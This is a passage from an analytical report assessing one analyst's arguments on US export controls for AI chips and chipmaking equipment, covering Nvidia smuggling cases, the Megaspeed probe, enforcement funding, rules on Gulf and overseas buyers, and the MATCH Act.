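In 2025 Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", and Nvidia dismissed reports of smuggling as "tall tales". Burnham quotes both remarks as signs that the industry will not police itself. On 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). He blamed a complicated supply chain in which Nvidia sells to computer makers, who sell finished machines to data centres and cloud providers.

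Huang still maintained that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that Huang also said the company had deployed a system called Fleet Intelligence to help locate its chips.

The admission discredits the 2025 denials, but it is weaker evidence that companies are incapable of checking their customers. Burnham's stronger point is that sellers have little incentive to check, since they get paid wherever the chips end up. Large orders do prompt some checks. Epoch AI quotes reporting that a $120 million order was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff, yet it still includes the broker's chips in its list of alleged smuggling. In the Super Micro case, the target of the deception was a government officer, so moving checks from companies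 to the state would not by itself have solved the problem.

### The Megaspeed affair

Burnham made these arguments in the spring of 2026, before the Megaspeed political scandal broke that November. Megaspeed, founded in 2023, bought large quantities of Nvidia hardware for data centres in Southeast Asia. US investigators suspect the company of diverting advanced chips to China, which it denies. The scandal broke when Jensen Huang admitted to an affair, reportedly with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. Beijing calls the espionage allegation baseless, and Jensen Huang told senators he did not believe it.

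The Commerce and Justice departments confirmed the investigation on 16 November. According to their joint statement, as summarised in The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026), Commerce began looking into Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia put the company on a "no sell" list, and federal agents visited its Singapore premises and interviewed Alice Huang. Local law enforcement took part, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). The Justice Department then took charge of the criminal investigation. The statement treats criminal conduct as suspected, referring to "any criminal conduct that may have occurred".

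The main evidence of diversion is that Nvidia's inspections did not account for all the processors Megaspeed imported. Bloomberg, as quoted by Epoch AI, reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while the inspections accounted for the equivalent of about 86,000. The missing 50,000 could be in China, but the gap alone does not prove it, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none were diverted. Jensen Huang told senators that Megaspeed had refused to let Nvidia staff inspect some servers still in their boxes. Servers like these might explain part of the shortfall, though the refusal was itself a warning sign.

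Nvidia's decision to stop selling to Megaspeed can support either side. Huang presents it as a response to the company's own inspections, which would make it an example of self-policing. But it came a month after Commerce had asked for the sales records, so government pressure may have prompted it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, relays Bloomberg's finding that hardware kept arriving afterward. These imports don't prove that Nvidia broke its own ban, because Megaspeed had another supplier, Aivres.

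Huang's account has shifted. In a prepared statement to House members on 1 December, he said that Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge", Curi (2026) reports in *Willful blindness*. According to *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a press release from the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republicans, he could not recall or did not know why Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. Two days later he explained the decision to the Senate and said he had become aware in 2025 that Megaspeed might be diverting chips.

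Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of ignoring reports about Megaspeed. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the Senate committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. If Bessent is right, a larger budget would not have been enough, because officials had the information and did not act on it.

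### Can Chinese firms buy the chips inside the United States?

Burnham argues that the law encourages smuggling. In the March brief, Burnham wrote that Chinese firms operating in the United States "can freely purchase advanced U.S. chips", because the controls apply only when a chip leaves the country. In CyberScoop, Burnham added that prosecutors therefore often charge smugglers only with evading customs enforcement and cannot charge them with obtaining the chips illicitly.

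The first part is narrowly correct. The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS writes, define an export mainly as sending an item out of the United States. If a Chinese company's American subsidiary buys a server and runs it in Texas, it has exported no hardware, and the seller normally needs no export licence.

"Freely" is an overstatement, however, because the same regulations forbid anyone to buy, sell, store or transfer a controlled item while knowing that someone intends to export it illegally. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a buyer or seller cannot avoid liability by deliberately not asking. A domestic purchase for smuggling is therefore already an offence, but it is hard for prosecutors to prove what the buyer knew. The law also does not stop a Chinese-owned firm from buying chips and keeping them in the country.

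Burnham misdescribes the charges in the leading example. Sun pleaded guilty to conspiracies to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States, and to an obstruction offence. The export-control count is the most serious, with a maximum of 20 years in prison, compared with five for conspiring to smuggle. The official Sun deceived worked for the Commerce Department, not customs. The March brief also contradicts itself within one sentence, stating that the loophole limits prosecutors to "export control violations" and then describing the Super Micro charges as "primarily customs violations".

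The loophole also had little to do with that case, because the buyer was a company in Southeast Asia. It is more relevant to the Florida case, in which a front company in the United States allegedly bought chips with Chinese money. But a rule against sales to Chinese firms would not have stopped a company posing as an American customer. Requiring sellers to find out who owns and funds the buyer might have stopped it.

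### What the spending comparison shows

To argue that enforcement is underfunded, Burnham compares the $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case with the $122 million the federal government spent policing export controls in 2025. The value of one alleged scheme was about 20 times the annual enforcement budget. This suggests how much money smugglers can make, and therefore spend on front companies and fake servers.

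Comparing the $2.5 billion with the $122 million does not show how much money BIS needs. The $2.5 billion is the sales value of goods over about two years, most of which went to the manufacturer, and the cost of an investigation is not proportional to the price of the goods. The servers contained about 80,000 chips by Epoch AI's count, but a single company ordered them, so one inspector who compared its orders with the size of its data centres could in principle have exposed the whole scheme. A hundred small shipments worth far less might take a hundred investigations. The $122 million also has to cover much more than AI chips.

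Burnham argues for more money without estimating how many foreign buyers BIS should visit, how many it can visit now, or what each extra visit would probably find. An argument that started from those estimates would be better. The March brief mentions staff shortages but does not give the number of agents or vacancies.

Congress has already increased BIS's total budget by 23 percent, from $191 million in fiscal year 2025 to $235 million in 2026. Penalties can also exceed the cost of enforcement. The law allows BIS to fine a company up to twice the value of an illegal transaction, and in February 2026 the equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million over shipments to SMIC, roughly double Burnham's figure for a year of enforcement spending. Fines go to the Treasury, not BIS, but they suggest that more investigators could pay for themselves. This is a stronger argument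 for Burnham's conclusion than the comparison with $2.5 billion.

### Burnham's remedies

Burnham wants Congress to require closer checks on customers before a sale. In the Super Micro scheme, a seller that asked where the buyer would install the servers should have noticed that the buyer had no room for them. But prosecutors say people connected to the seller ran the scheme, so a check would have to involve someone with no stake in the sale, such as an outside auditor. It would also have to continue after delivery, since a genuine data centre can resell its machines later. Legitimate buyers would face delays and paperwork, which would be hardest on small cloud companies without compliance departments. Burnham has not specified how large an order would trigger a check or what the penalty would be for a careless one.

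Since 19 November 2026, the administration has required exporters to obtain licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers, according to Morrison Foerster. This lets the government examine buyers in the countries where several of the alleged schemes operated, but it gives BIS more applications to process, which makes Burnham's request for staff more urgent.

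More agents would help most abroad, where BIS has to verify that chips are still where the buyer said they would be. The agents would need cooperation from local authorities, as in Singapore, and enough technical skill to tell a working server from a dummy. Burnham also wants BIS to work more closely with the FBI, which has more investigators and more experience with Chinese espionage. The Megaspeed case shows the limits of cooperation between agencies, since Commerce and Justice were both involved by mid-2025 and were still describing an investigation in November 2026.

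Burnham's last request needs no funding. Before President Trump's planned trip to Beijing in the spring of 2026, Burnham urged the administration not to drop prosecutions in return for trade concessions. He cited no case in which it had done so, but the concern was reasonable given the July 2025 deal over design software and rare-earth magnets. A president who rules out such trades gives up some bargaining power. But a larger enforcement budget will do less to deter smugglers if they expect a future trade deal to end their cases.

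## Proposed rules on overseas buyers and chipmaking equipment

### From quotas to conditions

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 set out, country by country, who could buy advanced AI chips. Burnham explained in the FDD brief of 14 January that close partners such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could import the chips easily, while most other countries got quotas. China and Russia stayed under slightly expanded versions of the existing restrictions. The legal affairs site Lawfare described the quotas as hard limits on each country's annual chip imports and noted that they applied to the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

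A country could exceed its quota by applying for an exception or striking a deal with Washington. American companies that met government security standards could export additional chips, but had to keep enough of their AI computing power in the United States. The quotas limited smuggling by capping the number of imported chips available to divert, but they also restricted many buyers with no connection to China.

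Burnham raised no objection to the quotas in January and urged the incoming administration to finalise the rule. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. Three days later, in FDD's *Trump Administration Discards Proposed Framework for Preventing Diversion of AI Tech* (2025), Burnham wrote that the rule's "rigidity" would have held back the AI industries of American allies. Burnham still thought the rule would probably have done a lot to keep the chips from China, and that dropping it would let China exploit older gaps.

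Burnham's aim was the same as in January, but he now proposed conditions in place of quotas. Customers could buy freely if they screened foreign investment, matched American export controls, invested in research security and aligned with American foreign policy. A country under a quota had to negotiate its way out, whereas Burnham wanted published conditions that any country could choose to meet.

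FDD's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a public comment dated 15 May, sets out similar conditions in more detail. It names no author and cites Burnham's work only in its notes, so it is safer to treat it as FDD's position. FDD wanted data-centre security standards to also cover contractors and communications systems. It wanted BIS to check how countries screen foreign students' visas and protect university laboratories, particularly in the Gulf, where China funds AI research.

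Two of FDD's six recommendations have little to do with diversion. They would favour countries that support American foreign policy and countries whose AI regulations don't discriminate against American firms. It is fairly easy to check whether a country has an investment-screening law, but the current administration decides what counts as "alignment", which undercuts Burnham's wish for transparent conditions. The conditions also mostly assess governments, while the schemes alleged in known smuggling cases used companies that lied about where servers were going, so a country with excellent laws on foreign investment could still host a front company.

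### The Emirates

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported on American intelligence from 2022 suggesting that G42, the UAE's leading AI company, had provided Huawei with flight software technology that improved Chinese air-to-air missiles. In FDD's *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China Should Throw Sand* (2025), Burnham urged the administration to review the intelligence and consider suspending technology transfers to the UAE and revoking existing export licences.

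Burnham acknowledged that the report was unconfirmed, but opened the brief by suggesting that the United States had "inadvertently green-lit funding" for Chinese missile technology. Nothing he wrote supports that suggestion. The brief describes a transfer of technology, not money, and the intelligence predates the Gulf chip deals of May 2025 by three years. Burnham also attributed the Entity List to the Treasury, although the Commerce Department runs it.

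The administration instead made it easier for Gulf buyers to get American chips. On 19 November 2025 Commerce authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to Soliman (2026) in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*. In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into a more favoured group of countries and set up a system for approving individual companies there. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* warned that the change might make it easier for China to use American chips in Middle Eastern data centres.

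BIS justified the decision on grounds close to Burnham's conditions. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), the agency cited the UAE's support for American security interests and its promises to protect technology from diversion. Burnham would presumably want proof that the UAE had kept those promises, but conditions this broad can justify approving the buyer he wanted to cut off.

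### Chinese companies abroad

Chinese companies can also buy chips through subsidiaries outside China. On 31 May 2026 BIS published guidance confirming that exporters need a licence to sell advanced chips to these subsidiaries. In FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), Burnham traced the problem to May 2025, when Commerce stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. He wrote that the rule had required these licences and that Commerce never clarified whether the requirement still applied.

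BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) dates the requirement to 17 November 2023, when the October 2023 controls took effect. The AI Diffusion Rule moved the requirement for the most powerful chips into a new section on worldwide licensing. BIS then stopped enforcing the new parts of that section, and exporters asked whether the older requirement was still in force. Burnham is right that the cancellation created the doubt, but it did so only because the AI Diffusion Rule, which he had wanted finalised, had moved the requirement.

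BIS maintains that the requirement had applied all along. It acknowledged receiving questions about the requirement but did not admit failure. The "admission" is Burnham's inference. Burnham's criticism is still fair, because leaving exporters in doubt for a year about such an important rule is a failure of administration.

The brief is also unclear about whether the sales broke the law. Burnham writes that Commerce "partially suspended" the controls, which would make sales during the suspension lawful, but he calls the chips "unlawfully procured" and wants the department to revoke access to them. If BIS is right that the requirement never lapsed, unlicensed sellers broke the law and BIS failed to stop them. If it did lapse, Burnham's remedy would punish companies for buying chips legally. For now, BIS is letting "bona fide" data-centre operators keep using their chips if they otherwise follow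 the regulations.

Nobody has published a reliable count of these sales. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese owned subsidiaries located outside China* repeats a claim that they involved hundreds of thousands of chips, and suggests that the loophole could help explain a 366 percent rise in chip shipments to Malaysia. Burnham also points to surging orders from Southeast Asia, but the region was building many data centres anyway. He overstates the case when he claims "clear evidence" that companies tied to the Chinese military gained computing power this way. The brief cites documents showing that the PLA sought Nvidia chips, but they don't show that subsidiaries supplied them.

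A Chinese company could also rent chips. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips. According to the bureau's announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the text, which is surprising because the bureau normally writes export controls.

Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster. An H200 scores about 15,800 (1,979 trillion operations per second times 8 bits), so the limit equals about 760 H200s, which is low for training a leading model. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so it is harder to stay below the limit by splitting up the chips. Data centres that already provide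 Chinese customers with more than the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

Burnham's 2025 proposal would have rewarded a country such as Malaysia for improving its safeguards. Under the November rule's country-based licensing, a Malaysian company needs a licence no matter how good those safeguards are, while an American competitor operating nearby may not need one.

### Why Burnham focuses on equipment

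All these rules concern chips that China buys or rents. In *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (FDD, 3 April 2026), Burnham called access to advanced chipmaking technology "the last major hurdle" for China's domestic AI industry. Chinese companies can design AI chips and build models, but the country's foundries can't make enough advanced chips. Burnham noted that the largest Chinese data centre using domestic chips reportedly had 9,000 of them, about 1 percent of the number in the largest American data centre.

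The most important machines are for lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. The most advanced ones use extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and it cannot sell them to China. Chinese foundries instead use ASML's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and expose the wafer several times to print finer patterns. This works, but it is slower and leaves more room for error. The machines also need regular maintenance from their manufacturers. FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) argues that tighter sales rules and an end to servicing could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years.

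"Last major hurdle" is roughly right if equipment includes the specialised machines for making high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's main bottleneck.

Burnham describes SMIC as an important supplier to the PLA. Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, has mostly made simpler chips. In FDD's *Commerce Department Seeks To Undercut Chinese AI Sector by Targeting Chipmakers* (29 April 2026), Burnham relayed a Reuters report that Hua Hong had developed the ability to make 7-nanometre chips (the figure names a generation of manufacturing technology) and was in line to take over some of SMIC's work for Huawei. A second foundry at this level would make Huawei less dependent on SMIC, but the reported ability doesn't show how many working chips Hua Hong can produce.

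In April, the Commerce Department sent letters to Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA, three large American equipment makers, ordering them to stop selling to several facilities owned by Hua Hong and its subsidiary Huali. Such letters take effect quickly because the department doesn't have to write a general rule, but they bind only the companies that receive them. Burnham pointed out that ASML was still servicing machines in China and that Tokyo Electron of Japan was still selling to Chinese firms. His brief of 3 April had implied that ASML stopped servicing its high-end machines in China in April 2024.

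In 2023 Japan began requiring licences to export 23 types of chipmaking equipment, and the Netherlands began requiring them for ASML's more advanced DUV machines. The Dutch government added two older models in 2024. These controls don't cover everything that American rules do, and American toolmakers complain that they lose sales to foreign competitors.

### The MATCH Act

On 2 April 2026, House members from both parties introduced a bill to close those gaps, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The original text has two main prohibitions. The first applies to all of China and covers equipment that China cannot produce in volume at a comparable standard, including every DUV immersion machine and the tools that make vertical connections in stacked memory. It exempts existing foreign-owned factories in China. The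 second applies to particular facilities, including those of SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. These facilities would lose access to a much wider range of products and to servicing, including remote repairs, software updates and training.

Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. If they did not, American agencies would have to impose them on equipment from those countries, either by claiming jurisdiction over the machines or by restricting the American components inside them. Any amount of controlled American content would make a foreign machine subject to American jurisdiction.

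Under the original text, allies would have to implement the controls within 150 days. If they had only made progress by then, they could get a single extension of up to 90 days, provided four American agencies agreed. Burnham's brief of 3 April makes this deadline sound more lenient than it is, because he wrote that allies would have 150 days to "demonstrate progress".

Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* reports that the sponsors soon removed some of the bill's restrictions after allies and American technology companies objected, but kept the countrywide restriction on DUV immersion machines. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article republished by Senator Banks's office, reported that senators planned to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress was still negotiating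 the text by late November, according to the Chinese technology news site 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). As of 5 December, the bill is not law.

### Persuading allies or forcing them

On 3 April Burnham advised Washington to put "cooperation over coercion" and to leave "unilateral controls as a last resort". On 29 April Burnham still wanted to work with Japan and the Netherlands, but recommended "raising the possibility" of using the Foreign Direct Product Rule against their equipment. The two positions are compatible, since a government can threaten a measure it hopes not to use, but such a threat is itself coercive, and the emphasis changed in less than four weeks. By July Burnham was asking Congress to tighten controls on this equipment. Burnham has not explained the change.

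The MATCH Act would allow time for diplomacy first, but American agencies would have to turn to the last resort once a deadline passed, even if talks were going well. This is more consistent with Burnham's distrust of the Commerce Department's discretion than with the advice of 3 April.

Dutch politicians object mainly to being coerced. Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Rob Jetten has called the bill "extremely unwise" and that the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". Sjoerdsma warned that ASML might become unable to do any business in China. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies must agree on controls rather than impose them, according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), an article from the Chinese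 state media outlet People's Daily Online. The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) reports that Jetten announced a direct appeal to Congress in December.

China accounts for about 20 percent of ASML's sales this year, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. ASML could face penalties from both the US and China, because China adopted regulations in April that let it retaliate against foreign laws it considers unlawfully extraterritorial.

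Supporters of the bill can reply that purely American controls also have drawbacks. If Lam Research has to stop selling to Hua Hong and Tokyo Electron takes the order, the American company loses money and the Chinese foundry still gets its machine. This is a good argument for common rules, but not for imposing them in 150 days. Burnham also wants allied governments to cooperate on industrial cybersecurity, because Chinese hackers have targeted Taiwanese chipmakers and ASML reported thousands of security incidents in 2023, but Washington would be asking the Dutch for that help while overriding their export policy.

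### Whether a ban would speed up Chinese toolmaking

ASML argues that a ban would backfire by speeding up the development of Chinese equipment. Members of the Dutch parliament made a similar argument in a letter to Congress, warning that Washington could undermine the lead it wants to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). ASML has a commercial interest in opposing a ban, but the argument is plausible. A foundry that can buy a proven Dutch machine has little reason to risk its production on an untested Chinese one. If it can't buy one, Chinese toolmakers gain a customer and the revenue and practical experience they need to improve. Chinese companies likewise turned to Huawei for AI chips as access to Nvidia became uncertain.

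Burnham answers, as he does in the dispute over chip sales, that China was pursuing self-reliance long before the controls. The brief of 3 April describes nearly a decade of heavy subsidies for domestic chipmaking, so Beijing would keep trying even if ASML could sell freely. But this doesn't answer ASML's argument about how quickly China would become self-reliant. The Chinese government can pay for a domestic machine without persuading a foundry to rely on it, and a ban would remove the foundry's alternative.

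The original bill contains a better reply because it would also cut Chinese equipment makers off from American technology and components. They would gain customers but lose some of the parts they need. The bill focuses on machines for which China has no comparable substitute in volume production, which should take the longest to replace. How long is uncertain, and Burnham's April briefs give no estimate. A ban that delayed China's advanced chip production by five years could be worthwhile even if China's equipment industry ended up stronger, but a delay of one or two years would be much harder to justify.
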